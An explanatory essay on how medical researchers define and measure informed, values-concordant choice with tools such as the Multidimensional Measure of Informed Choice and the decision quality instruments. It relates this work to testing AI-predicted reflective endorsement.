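# Measuring informed and values-concordant choice: patient decision aid research and the testing of AI-predicted reflective endorsement

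## Informed choice, values and reflective endorsement

Many medical decisions have no single right answer, because the options differ in ways that matter more to some patients than to others. For about three decades, medical researchers have built tools that help patients with such decisions, along with questionnaires that check whether the patient understood the options and chose one that fit what she cares about. Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) propose that an AI system should act on what a person would approve of after learning the facts and thinking them over. Such a system has to predict the person's approval, and somebody then has to check the prediction. The medical work is relevant to that check because medical researchers have long compared real people's choices with what those people know and care about.

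Suppose a 66-year-old woman has osteoarthritis of the knee, a disease in which the joint's cartilage wears away. Walking hurts, she sleeps badly, and a course of physiotherapy has helped a little. Her surgeon can replace the joint. Most people who have the operation get pain relief, but recovery is slow, there is a small risk of infection or a blood clot, some patients still have pain, and the artificial joint may one day wear out. If she stays with physiotherapy, she avoids the slow recovery and the risks of surgery and can still have the operation later, though her knee may get worse in the meantime.

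Even if the surgeon could give her each of these probabilities exactly, she would still have to decide how much each result matters to her. A neighbour with the same X-ray and the same probabilities, who misses hill walking and does not mind hospitals, could sensibly choose the operation. She could sensibly decline it because her husband needs her care every day. Researchers call such a decision *preference-sensitive* because the best option depends on how the person weighs the benefits and harms.

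She also could not find out whether she chose well by waiting to see how the knee turns out. Sepucha, Borkhoff and colleagues (2013), in *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids*, compare such a decision to a bet, which should be judged by the odds at the time, not the result. If she has the operation for good reasons and then suffers a rare complication, the hospital can learn something about its surgery, but the complication does not make her decision worse. They add that judging by health outcomes requires a common standard, such as "longer life is better", which patients do not share. Some decline chemotherapy because they would rather avoid its side effects than live somewhat longer.

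A *decision aid* is a tool, often a booklet, video or website, for people in this position. According to the Cochrane review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), an aid must at a minimum make the decision explicit, give evidence on the options and their benefits and harms, and help users clarify what matters to them. An aid for the knee patient would name the choice between surgery and physiotherapy, give the chances of relief and of complications, and ask her, for instance, to rate how much she minds a long recovery.

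There are also formal standards, the International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS). By the time of the IPDAS Collaboration's *IPDAS Second Round*, an early consultation on what makes a good aid, the Cochrane team had compiled over 500 aids in use or under test, but there was no agreed way to tell the good ones from the bad. Volk, Lewis and colleagues (2026) published the latest standards in *Updated International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS version 5.0)*. The accompanying *PolicyBrief IPDAS 5.0* separates the criteria an aid must meet to count as a decision aid from those that reduce the risk of harmful bias. To qualify, an aid must, among other things, describe the health condition, identify its audience, and list the options, including "wait and see" where relevant. The criteria came from a vote by 202 people in 26 countries, with a threshold of 66% agreement in each of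 four groups of voters.

Researchers have tested decision aids in many randomised trials, and to do so they first had to say what a good decision is.

### From the effective decision to informed choice

Most of them use a definition that Annette O'Connor, a Canadian nursing researcher, set out with Linda O'Brien-Pallas in 1989. Later authors quote it in slightly different words. In the version quoted in *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* (Sprosen, Re and colleagues, 2026), an *effective decision* is "informed, consistent with values and congruent with behaviour".

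The knee patient can fall short of this definition in several ways. If she agrees to surgery in the belief that an artificial joint never fails, her decision is not informed. If she understands everything, cares most about staying out of hospital, and agrees only because her daughter keeps pressing her, the decision does not match her values. If she settles on surgery and never books it, she has not acted on her decision. The definition does not specify which option she should take, so she and her neighbour can choose opposite treatments and both decide effectively.

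Marteau, Dormandy and Michie (2001), in *A measure of informed choice*, define an *informed choice* as one "based on relevant knowledge, consistent with the decision-maker's values and behaviourally implemented". Ghanouni, Renzi and colleagues (2016), in *Common methods of measuring 'informed choice' in screening participation*, quote almost the same words as a definition of an *effective decision*, so "informed choice" is largely a new name for "effective decision". Marteau and her co-authors added a way of scoring it, the Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice (MMIC).

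Another descendant is *decision quality*, which Sepucha and colleagues define by how well informed patients are and how closely the treatment they get fits what they want from it. This makes quality a matter of degree. It also makes quality depend on the treatment the patient receives, so a hospital can lower it by steering her to a different treatment after she has decided. O'Connor's own Ottawa Decision Support Framework defines a good decision slightly differently. *Development and feasibility testing of decision support for patients*, a trial protocol, reports the framework's definition as a decision based on the best available evidence and the patient's *informed* values for the outcomes. Under this definition, she must have considered her values in light of the evidence, rather than simply acting on what she wanted when she arrived.

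Measures in this literature also differ in whether they assess being informed or feeling informed. The items on effective decisions in O'Connor's Decisional Conflict Scale (*User Manual*, 1993) measure whether the patient feels that her choice is informed, shows what is important to her, is one she will stick with, and satisfies her. *Validation of a decisional conflict scale* (1995), which introduced the scale, accordingly uses the term "perceived" effective decision making. A patient who wrongly believes that artificial knees last forever may still feel very well informed. Sepucha and colleagues therefore count feeling informed as part of the decision-making *process* and want factual questions to measure decision quality.

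Researchers define informed choice and related concepts differently, even though these concepts have shared origins. Sprosen and colleagues reviewed 16 systematic reviews of measures of these concepts and found no two identical definitions of the same concept. Even "relevant knowledge" is hard to define. In one surgical trial they cite, 88% of patients wanted to know how the operation would affect their activities in the short term, but only 62% wanted the technical details. It is unclear whether a patient who skipped those details should count as uninformed.

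Ghanouni and colleagues go further and doubt that informed choice is one measurable thing. They compare it to justice. Even if we defined a just verdict as one in which the jury weighed the necessary evidence and the sentence fitted society's values, people would dispute every step of scoring real trials as just or unjust. The comparison is good, but it mainly counts against a single yes-or-no rating. Parts of informed choice can still be measured, such as whether the knee patient knows that an artificial joint can wear out. Ghanouni and colleagues propose treating informed choice as several outcomes, which keeps the measurable parts without requiring an overall rating.

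### Consent and shared decision making

Informed choice differs from *informed consent*, which gives a surgeon permission to operate. Sprosen and colleagues reproduce a standard list of five conditions for consent: competence, disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and the consent itself. The knee patient could meet all five and still agree to an operation that suits her badly, because none of them concerns whether the operation fits what she cares about. People also make informed choices when nobody is asking for their permission. Someone who reads an invitation to cancer screening, thinks about it and throws it away may have made a good informed choice without speaking to a doctor.

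*Shared decision making* is a process in which a patient, perhaps with her family, reaches a decision with one or more health professionals. It may lead to an informed choice, as its advocates hope, but either can occur without the other. A patient can decide well alone with a decision aid, or have a friendly, thorough conversation and still end up with the wrong operation for her.

### Values, preferences and attitudes

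All of these definitions use the word "values", which the field has used loosely. Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021) therefore adopted working definitions in *Clarifying Values*, where *values* are whatever matters to a person in a given health decision. They include her feelings about particular features of a treatment, such as a scar or a general anaesthetic, and wider concerns such as her goals, religion or family duties. She need not have expressed her values in numbers or even in words.

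*Preferences* are narrower than values. A preference is how desirable or acceptable a patient finds an option or a state of health, on its own or compared with others. The knee patient prefers physiotherapy to surgery, and the value that explains this preference is her need to be at home for her husband. When she cannot have everything she values, she has to make a tradeoff, such as accepting some pain in return for staying at home.

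In these studies, an *attitude* is an overall positive or negative evaluation of one option. Screening studies often measure attitudes even though their definitions refer to values. In an example from Ghanouni and colleagues, researchers describe a test as a bit unpleasant but simple to do at home, and ask people whether this makes them feel against screening, unsure or for it. Such a question is short and answerable. But the knee patient may feel favourable towards both surgery and physiotherapy, in which case her attitude to surgery does not show which she prefers. Her attitude may also rest on a mistake. If she dislikes the operation because she wrongly thinks she will never kneel again, refusing it would fit her attitude without serving what she values.

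### Reflective endorsement

*Reflective endorsement* is a person's approval of a choice or judgement after they have been informed and have thought it over. The knee patient reflectively endorses physiotherapy if she still approves of staying with it after learning what each option involves and taking time to consider them. A preference she stated in the first five minutes of her appointment does not count as reflective endorsement, even if she stated it firmly.

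The idea has a history in moral philosophy, where *full-information accounts* of a person's good hold, roughly, that what is good for you is what you would want if you knew enough and reasoned well. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), proposed a test for single desires, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts vividly to mind and sees whether the desire survives. If the knee patient's dread of anaesthetics comes from a family story about an uncle, and would fade once she had properly taken in how rare such accidents are, the dread fails Brandt's test.

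In "Moral Realism" (1986), Peter Railton imagines a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk. He does not know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids, and in Railton's view this is why clear fluids are good for him. Railton asks what the informed self would want *for the uninformed one* because the two are in different positions. For example, a knee patient who knew everything would not need a second opinion, but she might well want her actual self to get one.

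Both accounts rest on a hypothetical, fully informed person. David Sobel and Connie Rosati objected in the 1990s that such a person might be impossible, since nobody can hold vivid knowledge of every life open to them in mind at once, and taking in one such life may change how they see the next. This objection is contested when applied to theories of what is good for people, but it is decisive for anyone who wants to measure reflective endorsement, because no researcher can interview a fully informed patient.

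AI researchers took up the idea all the same. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed under the name "coherent extrapolated volition" that such a system should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. A recent version has some mathematics. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, consider the whole course of events τ that a person and an AI system go through together, and the preferences θ_T that the person has at the end of it. They then require that

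D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where D is the person's dissatisfaction with what happened, as she judges it by her final preferences, and ε is the most dissatisfaction that the system may cause. D is high when she would, looking back, have preferred some change that was readily available.

This is looser than the definition above, because the final standpoint is later but not necessarily better informed. A patient whom the system had talked into surgery with false figures might still be content with the decision afterward. Kanwal and Tran recognize this and list accurate beliefs and limits on manipulation as separate requirements.

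A *predicted reflective endorsement* is a model's forecast, made before a person reflects, of what they would endorse on reflection. Suppose one AI system predicts that the knee patient would endorse physiotherapy, and another predicts surgery. If nobody informs her or gives her time to think, there is no way to show that either prediction is wrong. If she does reflect and goes against a prediction, the system's designers can always reply that she would have agreed with it after more reflection. The predictions can be tested only if someone specifies in advance what she will learn, how long she will have, and which answer or action will count as her endorsement. This replaces the philosophers' ideal with an outcome that a researcher can record.

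Even then, the record is indirect. Kanwal and Tran treat preferences and well-being as hidden quantities that a system must infer from behaviour, feedback and language, and they cite experiments in which how a question was asked changed the answer. For instance, people judge a treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive it than when told how many die, although the figures are equivalent.

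### The two ideas part by part

Informed choice and reflective endorsement both require information. For informed choice, researchers decide which facts are relevant and how many of them a patient must know. Full-information accounts set no such limit, but a practical test of reflective endorsement would need one.

An informed choice has to fit the patient's values, which researchers usually ask her about around the time of the decision. Reflection may change those values. The knee patient may begin by caring only about pain and discover, after a week of thought, that she minds depending on other people more than she minds the pain. Reflective endorsement concerns her view after that week. The medical definitions also require less deliberation than reflective endorsement does. Witteman and colleagues state that clarifying one's values does not require rational deliberation about each option.

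An informed choice is incomplete until the person makes the choice and acts on it. But a person can reflectively endorse a choice that somebody else made, or a judgement that calls for no action.

*Later approval* is not part of the definition of informed choice, so a patient can make an informed choice and regret it a year later. Medical researchers disagree about whether to measure such regret when they judge a decision aid. Sepucha and colleagues report one argument that researchers should ask about the decision-making process just before and just after the patient uses the aid, because hindsight affects later answers, especially when the treatment has gone badly. Others reply that researchers should follow patients over time, because patients keep interpreting a decision long after making it. Reflective endorsement is a form of approval, but it must come from information and thought,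 and approval after a decision can have other causes. Kanwal and Tran cite a long line of psychological experiments in which people came to value an option more simply because they had chosen it.

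## How a choice is classified as informed

Marteau and colleagues developed the MMIC for pregnant women deciding whether to be screened for Down syndrome. Other researchers have since adapted it to cancer screening, newer prenatal tests and drug treatment for multiple sclerosis. In each version, researchers measure a person's knowledge, attitude and behaviour, give each measurement one of two labels, and use the combination of labels to classify the choice as "informed" or "uninformed".

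### From three scores to one verdict

Suppose a 50-year-old woman is invited to breast screening by mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. She first answers a set of knowledge questions (the original MMIC has eight) and gets a point for each correct answer. She then rates her attitude to having the test on four seven-point scales between opposites such as "beneficial" and "harmful", which gives a total from 4 to 28. Finally, the researchers check whether she had the test (*uptake*). Some studies question people before the appointment and use their intention to attend instead.

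The researchers label each woman's knowledge good or poor and her attitude to the test positive or negative, and record whether she had the test. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations, of which only two count as informed. In both, the woman has good knowledge, and she either has a positive attitude and had the test or has a negative attitude and did not have it.

Berens, Reder and colleagues (2015) published the numbers for all eight in *Informed Choice in the German Mammography Screening Program*. They surveyed women who had just turned 50 and had received their first invitation, and used intention instead of uptake.

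| Knowledge | Attitude | Intends to attend | Verdict | Women (of 3,601) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Positive | Yes | Informed | 922 (25.6%) |
| Sufficient | Negative | No | Informed | 54 (1.5%) |
| Sufficient | Positive | No | Uninformed | 125 (3.5%) |
| Sufficient | Negative | Yes | Uninformed | 33 (0.9%) |
| Insufficient | Positive | Yes | Uninformed | 2,040 (56.7%) |
| Insufficient | Negative | No | Uninformed | 96 (2.7%) |
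| Insufficient | Positive | No | Uninformed | 286 (7.9%) |
| Insufficient | Negative | Yes | Uninformed | 45 (1.2%) |

Only 27% of the women made an informed choice, and for most of the others, insufficient knowledge was the only reason their choice didn't qualify. Women's plans matched their attitudes about equally often whether they had sufficient knowledge (86%) or not (87%). In this survey, then, whether a choice was classified as informed depended mostly on where Berens and colleagues set the threshold for sufficient knowledge.

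### Why attitudes stand in for values

The attitude scales come from the psychologist Icek Ajzen's *theory of planned behaviour*. According to the theory, a person's intention to act depends on her attitude to the action, what she thinks others expect of her, and how able she feels to do it. Her attitude depends on what results she expects from the action and how much she cares about them.

Researchers have a reason to use attitudes as a stand-in for values, because a person's attitude depends partly on what she cares about. A woman who believes that a mammogram can find cancer early, and who cares a great deal about that, will tend to rate screening as beneficial. The knowledge questions are a partial safeguard against attitudes based on a mistaken belief, but they help only when one of them happens to cover that belief.

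The MMIC does not cover the other two influences on intention, social expectations and perceived control. Researchers can measure them alongside it. *Does a decision aid improve informed choice in mammography screening?*, the protocol for a German trial, lists both as separate outcomes.

### How much knowledge is enough

Marteau and colleagues originally split knowledge scores at the median, so a woman was classed as having good knowledge if she scored in the top half of the sample. If a clinic's patients typically get two questions out of eight right, about half of them will still be classed as having "good" knowledge. If the clinic then rewrites its leaflet and everyone gets four more questions right, a new median split will again put about half of them in each group. Ghanouni and colleagues point out that Marteau and colleagues recognised that words like "good" imply an absolute standard,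 and hoped one would follow. Fifteen years later, Ghanouni and colleagues found little progress towards one.

The DECIMS trial, in which nurses coach people with multiple sclerosis through decisions about drug treatment, uses a different rule. Its protocol, *Evaluator-blinded trial evaluating nurse-led immunotherapy DEcision Coaching* (Rahn, Köpke and colleagues, 2015), sets the knowledge threshold at the score that the top 30% of patients reach before the coaching begins. The threshold then stays fixed, so the share of patients above it can grow as they learn. But it still depends on how much the patients knew at the start, so a poorly informed group would get a lower threshold.

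Most later studies fix a number of correct answers in advance:

- Lust, Bronsgeest and colleagues (2023), in *Informed choice and routinization of the second-trimester anomaly scan*, required 4 out of 6 from Dutch women who had opted for a scan that looks for physical abnormalities in the fetus.
- Roberto, Colombo and colleagues (2017), in *Personalised informed choice on evidence and controversy on mammography screening*, set 8 out of 13 in the protocol for an Italian trial.
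- Berens and colleagues required 4 out of 7.
- Krohn-Hansen, Bjorvatn and colleagues (2026), in *Translation and adaptation of the multidimensional measure of informed choice*, give a threshold of 9 out of 12 for a prenatal blood test, plus a correct answer to one particular question, about which conditions the test covers.

These thresholds range from 57% to 75% of the questions, but the percentages are not comparable because some questionnaires are much easier than others. The Dutch questionnaire had six true-or-false statements, and a woman who guessed at all of them would get at least four right about a third of the time. The pass rate was 90% among the Dutch women and 32% among the German women, whose questions were multiple-choice. This difference does not show that Dutch women understand scans far better than German women understand mammograms.

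Even with a single questionnaire, the threshold can greatly change the result. Ghanouni and colleagues cite a Dutch breast-screening survey in which raising the threshold from 8 to 13 correct answers out of 13 cut the share of women classified as having made an informed choice from 88% to 19%, based on the same answers. Berens and colleagues contrast their own 27% with a Dutch figure of 88%, which appears to be the highest result from the same survey. Much of the apparent difference between the two countries may therefore come from the questions and the threshold.

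### Which facts count

Before setting a threshold, researchers have to decide what to ask, and there is no neutral way to do so. One example is *overdiagnosis*, in which screening finds a cancer that would never have caused trouble, so the patient gets treatment she did not need. Some people think nobody can make an informed choice about breast screening without knowing about overdiagnosis. Others think the information is useful but not essential, or that it will only frighten people. Ghanouni and colleagues explain that expert guidelines do not settle the disagreement, because the experts' own values influence what they include.

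Researchers could instead ask the public what people need to know. In one survey that Ghanouni and colleagues describe, most older British adults said they wanted all the available information about the risks and benefits of screening, which is more than a leaflet could contain. In other research, some members of the public wanted to leave out the risks to avoid putting people off. Sprosen and colleagues cite a British study of breast-screening leaflets in which experts wanted precise statistics but participants preferred simple explanations. It might be enough for a woman to know that screening saves lives, or she might need to know that it saves roughly one life for every 200 women screened.

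That figure is disputed, as are estimates of overdiagnosis, so researchers sometimes have to mark answers right or wrong on points where specialists disagree. Schoonen, van Agt and colleagues (2011), in *Informed decision-making in prenatal screening for Down's syndrome*, used expert consensus to choose the topics and questions for their knowledge measure. This makes the choice of questions less dependent on one research team, but it does not show that a patient must know every chosen fact to decide well.

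A total score also gives every fact the same weight. Under the Italian rule, a woman can miss five questions and still be classified as having adequate knowledge, even if she misses every question about harm, provided there are no more than five of them. The compulsory question in the Norwegian version prevents this for one fact. Ghanouni and colleagues suggest publishing the results for every question, so that readers who care most about overdiagnosis can see how many people understood it.

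### One woman, three verdicts

The attitude threshold causes similar trouble. Suppose the woman invited to screening knows enough by anyone's standard and has her mammogram. Roberto and colleagues use an attitude scale of six items, each worth 1 to 5 points, with totals from 6 to 30. She gives the middle answer to four items and a mildly favourable 4 to the other two, for a total of 20. Her position within the range is

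(20 − 6) / (30 − 6) = 14/24 ≈ 58%.

With the threshold at the midpoint of 18, her attitude is positive and agrees with her behaviour, so her choice is classified as informed. With the threshold of 24 that Roberto and colleagues use, her attitude is negative and conflicts with her behaviour, so the same choice is classified as uninformed. Lust and colleagues used a scale from 4 to 20, on which the same relative position is 4 + 0.58 × 16, or about 13.3. They treat scores from 10 to 14 as neutral and leave neutral women out of the calculation, so her choice would not be classified.

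There is a case for a high threshold, because most people like screening. A threshold at the midpoint classifies nearly everyone's attitude as positive, so whether a woman's choice matches her attitude depends almost entirely on whether she attended. But 24 is an odd threshold, because a woman can score 23 by answering five items favourably and the sixth neutrally. The Italian rule classifies her attitude as negative, so if she knows enough and decides against screening, her choice counts as informed. Raising the threshold therefore makes it harder for those who attend to count as informed and easier for those who stay away.

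### Neutral and ambivalent people

Berens and colleagues counted an exactly neutral score as positive. Lust and colleagues excluded neutral women, as did the British study *Offering non‐invasive prenatal testing as part of routine clinical service*. The version Krohn-Hansen and colleagues describe divides the attitude scale into three equal bands and leaves people in the middle band out of the calculation, although researchers can report results with or without them.

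Leaving out people with neutral attitudes can exclude a large part of a sample. In *Attitude, knowledge and informed choice towards prenatal screening for Down Syndrome*, 56 of 275 women (20%) had neutral attitudes, of whom 35 took the test and 21 declined. Behaviour matched attitude for 188 women, which is 68% of the full sample. Leaving out the neutral women raises this to 86% and makes the group look far more consistent than it was.

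A neutral score can reflect either indifference or strong feelings in both directions. On the German scale, where each of four items runs from −2 to +2, a woman who ticks the centre every time scores zero. So does a woman who rates the mammogram as very beneficial (+2) and fairly important (+1) but very uncomfortable (−2) and on balance a rather bad thing (−1). She may need much more help with her decision than the indifferent woman does. If both know enough and intend to have the mammogram, Berens and colleagues' rule classifies both as making an informed choice, while a rule that excludes neutral scores classifies neither. To tell them apart, researchers would have to look at the answers to each item or ask about the good and bad sides of the test in separate questions.

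A person can also like one option but prefer another. In the British study, some women declined the new prenatal blood test and went straight to an invasive test, which takes a sample from the womb. Many of them had a positive attitude to the blood test, so their choice would have counted as inconsistent under the usual rule. The researchers excluded these women, which avoided misclassifying them but also left out people who may have thought especially hard about what they wanted.

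### Adding deliberation

Under the original MMIC, a pregnant woman makes an informed choice if she knows the facts, likes the idea of a scan and attends, even if she went because it was the next scheduled appointment and never considered declining. Matthijs van den Berg and colleagues therefore added a requirement for deliberation, meaning that the person has weighed the pros and cons of the alternatives. Their scale has six statements, each scored from 1 to 5, and Lust and colleagues counted a total of 18 or more out of 30 as deliberation.

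Of the 831 women whose attitudes were not neutral, 455 (55%) made an informed choice. Another 290 met every condition except deliberation, so without that extra requirement the figure would have been 90%. Lust and colleagues take the lower figure as a sign that the scan has become partly routine in the Netherlands. They surveyed only women who had opted for the scan, so their study includes no informed refusals for comparison.

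Not everyone should necessarily have to deliberate, since someone with a settled view may have done her thinking years ago. Lust and colleagues suggest that women who already had children might not have deliberated again. Their analysis offers little support for this explanation, because first-time mothers had, if anything, lower odds of an informed choice, at 0.76 times those of other women (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 1.03).

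Deliberation also does not clearly help people act on their attitudes. Timmermans, Van den Berg and colleagues studied about 1,100 pregnant women deciding about Down syndrome screening. Women whose choices matched their attitudes had deliberated no more than women whose choices did not. Women who deliberated more did tend to rate their own decisions better, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.19). These results give researchers little reason to add the deliberation scale if they care only about whether behaviour matches attitudes. Something like it is still needed to study whether people thought the decision through, or whether they would endorse it on reflection, though the scale records only how much thinking people say they did. *Does an educational video for aneuploidy screening improve informed choice* reported informed choice without the deliberation requirement as its main outcome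 and with it as a secondary outcome, so readers can see how much the requirement changes the results.

### Declining information and missing the appointment

Some people would rather not know the details. Roberto and colleagues say that information about screening should respect women's "right not to know", and they designed their website so that a woman can stop reading whenever she feels ready to decide. But if she stops early and gets only six of the 13 questions right, her choice is classified as uninformed, even if she understood that there was more to read and had good reasons for skipping it.

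A woman who turned down the facts does lack information, so it is fair to classify her choice as uninformed. But it would be a mistake to infer that she decided badly or that the website failed her. A study could ask people whether they had wanted more information and report those who had not as a separate group. This would keep the knowledge standard while distinguishing women who turned down the facts from those who never had the chance to learn them.

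A woman who knows enough and wants a mammogram, but cannot get to the clinic because she has no transport or cannot take time off work, counts as uninformed because she has not acted on her choice. In the German survey, 125 women had sufficient knowledge and a positive attitude but did not intend to go, compared with 54 who made an informed choice to stay away. The survey does not show how many of the 125 faced an obstacle. Some may have been busy, and some may have been "positive" only because Berens and colleagues counted neutral scores that way.

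A screening service has good reason to identify such women because it may be able to offer them a different appointment. Labelling them "uninformed" would steer the service towards improving its leaflet, which would not help them get to the clinic. Questions about perceived control, like those in the German trial protocol, would help to identify them.

### The case for a single verdict

Despite these drawbacks, some researchers still want a yes-or-no answer, partly because the definition of an informed choice requires several conditions to be met together. If a patient understands everything but gets a treatment she did not want, her knowledge does not make up for it, and averaging her scores would hide the problem. A yes-or-no outcome is also easy to plan a trial around. Roberto and colleagues decided that the smallest difference in informed choice worth detecting was 10 percentage points,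 and calculated that they needed 816 women at follow-up to detect it.

There is also a statistical reason to combine the parts. Suppose that 60% of patients know enough and 80% make a choice that matches their attitude. The share who do both could be anything from 40% to 60%. Rahn and colleagues expected these percentages among coached patients and planned for 48% to make an informed choice. That figure is 0.6 × 0.8, which is correct only if knowledge and matching are unrelated. Researchers have to assess both in each patient to find the actual share.

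Ghanouni and colleagues prefer to keep knowledge, attitudes and attendance separate, because a combined measure can hide useful results. In their example, a new leaflet improves women's understanding of overdiagnosis and makes them less favourable to screening, but does not change attendance. Each of those results could be useful to officials. The combined measure might show only that fewer women had made an informed choice, because more of them now attended with a negative attitude. It could miss the gain in knowledge entirely if few women crossed the threshold for adequate knowledge. *Effectiveness of a decision aid for colorectal cancer screening*, a Danish study, also avoids a combined measure, on the grounds that any cut-off on a continuous scale would be arbitrary.

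These objections are strong against a study that reports only one percentage from one threshold, but weaker against the general practice of combining the parts. A table of all eight combinations, like the German one, shows how many people met each condition and how many met all of them. If the researchers also repeat the calculation at several thresholds, readers can see whether a difference between two groups persists or depends on the choice of threshold.

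## Calculating whether a choice matches a person's values

Researchers using the MMIC judge whether a choice fits a person's values by comparing her attitude with her behaviour. There are other methods, and two methods can give opposite results for the same patient. Sepucha and Ozanne reviewed the methods in *How to define and measure concordance between patients' preferences and medical treatments* (2010), and later reviewers adopted their framework. In it, researchers find out what the patient wants, find out what she chose or received, and calculate how well the two match.

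To find out what she wants, they can ask her to rate outcomes and features of the treatments, such as pain relief or a long recovery, or simply ask which treatment she prefers. They can then record which treatment she intends to have, or wait to see which one she gets. There are three main ways to do the final calculation:

- With a *direct match*, researchers check whether the patient chose or received the treatment she said she preferred.
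- With a *regression*, they take a group of patients and estimate how the patients' ratings relate to the treatments they had. They then check whether each patient had the treatment that the model predicts for someone with her ratings.
- With a *score*, they combine a patient's ratings with facts about how well each treatment delivers what she rated, and check whether she had the treatment with the higher total.

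Winn and colleagues updated the review in 2015. *Choosing treatment and screening options congruent with values* (Munro, Stacey and colleagues, 2016) covered only randomised trials of decision aids and included 18 of them. Sprosen and colleagues collected the results of all three reviews.

| | Sepucha and Ozanne | Winn and colleagues | Munro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the patient wants** | | | |
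| Ratings of outcomes or features | 32% | 70% | 89% |
| Preferred treatment, asked directly | 25% | 24% | 5% |
| Preference calculated with a model or score | 43% | 6% | 5% |
| **What researchers compare it with** | | | |
| Treatment or test received | 80% | 56% | 17% |
| Treatment or test intended | 19% | 43% | 72% |
| Other | 1% | 1% | 11% |
| **How they compare the two** | | | |
| Direct match | 49% | 49% | 6% |
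| Regression | 44% | 33% | 17% |
| MMIC | not listed | not listed | 44% |
| Other or not stated | 1% | 18% | 33% |

The columns are only roughly comparable, because some reviewers counted studies and others counted separate measures within studies. The use of models and scores appears to fall from 43% to 6% in five years. Practice is unlikely to have changed that fast, so the reviewers may have distinguished ratings from scores differently. The figure for direct matching in the trials is also misleadingly low, because the MMIC usually matches an attitude directly to a choice. Direct matching and the MMIC together account for up to half of the trials, about the same as in the earlier reviews.

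Not every version of the MMIC makes that comparison. In their 2013 overview of 86 trials, Sepucha and colleagues found only 13 that measured values concordance, six of which used some form of the MMIC. Some of the six counted a choice as informed if the patient knew enough, felt clear about her values and could name a treatment she preferred. A patient who was sure she cared most about avoiding surgery could have met these criteria and still chosen surgery. In one of the other seven trials, researchers asked men how concerned they were about dying of prostate cancer, then compared the average answers of men who did and did not have a screening test. This can show that worried men were more likely to be screened, but not whether any one man's choice matched his values.

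Many researchers also measured the match without checking what the patient knew. Only 27% of the measures in the 2010 review and 49% in the 2015 update came with an assessment of knowledge. Even fewer researchers (4% and 20%) reported whether the decision as a whole was informed.

Trials mostly use the treatment patients intend to choose, while the studies Sepucha and Ozanne reviewed mostly used the treatment they received. The two can differ, for example if the knee patient decides on surgery but her surgeon refuses to operate. Intention better measures how well a decision aid helped her decide, while treatment received better measures how well the hospital served her.

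Some measures also include the result. *Patient-Centered Measures of Goal Concordance in Geriatrics and Palliative Care*, a 2025 review of measures for older and seriously ill patients, lists how fully the patient achieved the outcome she wanted as a separate component. This is a reasonable thing to ask about a seriously ill patient's care, but the answer depends partly on luck.

### Decision Quality Instruments

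Sepucha led the development of several *Decision Quality Instruments*, questionnaires that each cover one medical decision and measure both knowledge and values concordance. In *Decision quality instrument for treatment of hip and knee osteoarthritis*, Sepucha, Stacey and colleagues (2011) describe the one the knee patient would fill in. They reviewed the evidence, held focus groups, and drew up a list of essential facts and a list of goals. They asked 88 patients and 51 clinical experts to rate both lists, and tested the wording in interviews with ten patients.

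The resulting questionnaire has a set of factual questions and seven goals, which patients rate from 0 (not at all important) to 10 (extremely important). The goals are to relieve pain, not to be limited in what one can do, and to avoid surgery, over-the-counter medicine, prescription medicine, a long recovery and costs. Sepucha and her co-authors sent the questionnaire to people who had a joint replaced in the past two years or who had discussed the operation with a doctor and decided against it, and 382 replied.

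Researchers used regression to measure values concordance. Their model estimated each patient's probability of having had surgery from the patient's goals, age, sex, education and affected joint. They counted treatment as matching a patient's goals if the probability was above 50% and the patient had surgery, or if it was 50% or lower and the patient did not. Only two of the seven goals clearly helped to predict treatment once the others were in the model. Each extra point for the goal of not being limited multiplied the odds of surgery by 1.58, and each extra point for the goal of avoiding surgery multiplied them by 0.81.

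By this measure, 73% of patients had a treatment that matched their goals. Treatment did not match goals for 41% of the patients who had not had surgery and 18% of those who had. Sepucha and colleagues advise caution with these figures. The patients rated their goals about a year after deciding, and might have rated them differently at the time. The model also uses the same weights for every patient, although one patient may care far more than another about a long recovery.

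The questionnaire for early breast cancer works in the same way. Women choose between mastectomy, which removes the whole breast, and lumpectomy, which removes the tumour and which doctors usually follow with radiation. Women live equally long after either, so the choice depends on how they feel about losing the breast, having radiation, and the chance of the cancer returning in the breast. Sepucha, Belkora and colleagues (2012) found in *Measuring decision quality* that 89% of women had the operation the model predicted.

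The researchers left out women who had a lumpectomy and then needed a mastectomy, often because the surgeon could not remove all the cancer the first time. These women might look as though they had received the wrong treatment for their goals, even though they no longer had a choice. The same problem arises with any measure of values concordance. If only one treatment is medically suitable, a mismatch between it and the patient's goals does not show that anyone decided badly.

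### The informed, patient-centred decision

Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston developed a yes-or-no measure, the *informed, patient-centred decision*, because hospitals need something simpler than a regression to monitor their decisions. In the measure's general form, a patient meets the standard if she scores at least 60% on the knowledge questions and receives the treatment she prefers.

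Massachusetts General Hospital's *Informed, Patient Centered Hip / Knee Replacement Surgery* (2024) explains how to calculate whether people who have had a joint replaced made an informed, patient-centred decision. To pass the knowledge test, a patient must answer at least three of five questions correctly. One asks how many people in 100 have a serious complication within three months of the operation (the correct answer is 4). A separate question asks which treatment the patient wanted, with the options surgery, non-surgical treatments and "I am not sure". The decision counts as informed and patient-centred only if the patient passes the knowledge test and answers "surgery".

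This is a direct match that uses no ratings of goals and no model. But the hospital surveys only people who had the operation, so it misses anyone who wanted surgery and did not get it. A surgeon could turn away half of the patients who wanted a new knee and still get a perfect result.

Researchers avoided this problem in DECIDE-OA, a trial comparing short and long decision aids for 1,911 patients with hip or knee osteoarthritis. They asked patients for their preference a week after the visit with the surgeon, and checked six months later which treatment they had received. According to Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimizing Decision Aids About Surgery for Hip or Knee Osteoarthritis*, 74% received the treatment they preferred, 10% had no clear preference, and 16% wanted surgery but had not had it. Of the 150 patients in this last group, 50 already had a date for the operation and counted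 as mismatches only because it fell after the six-month check.

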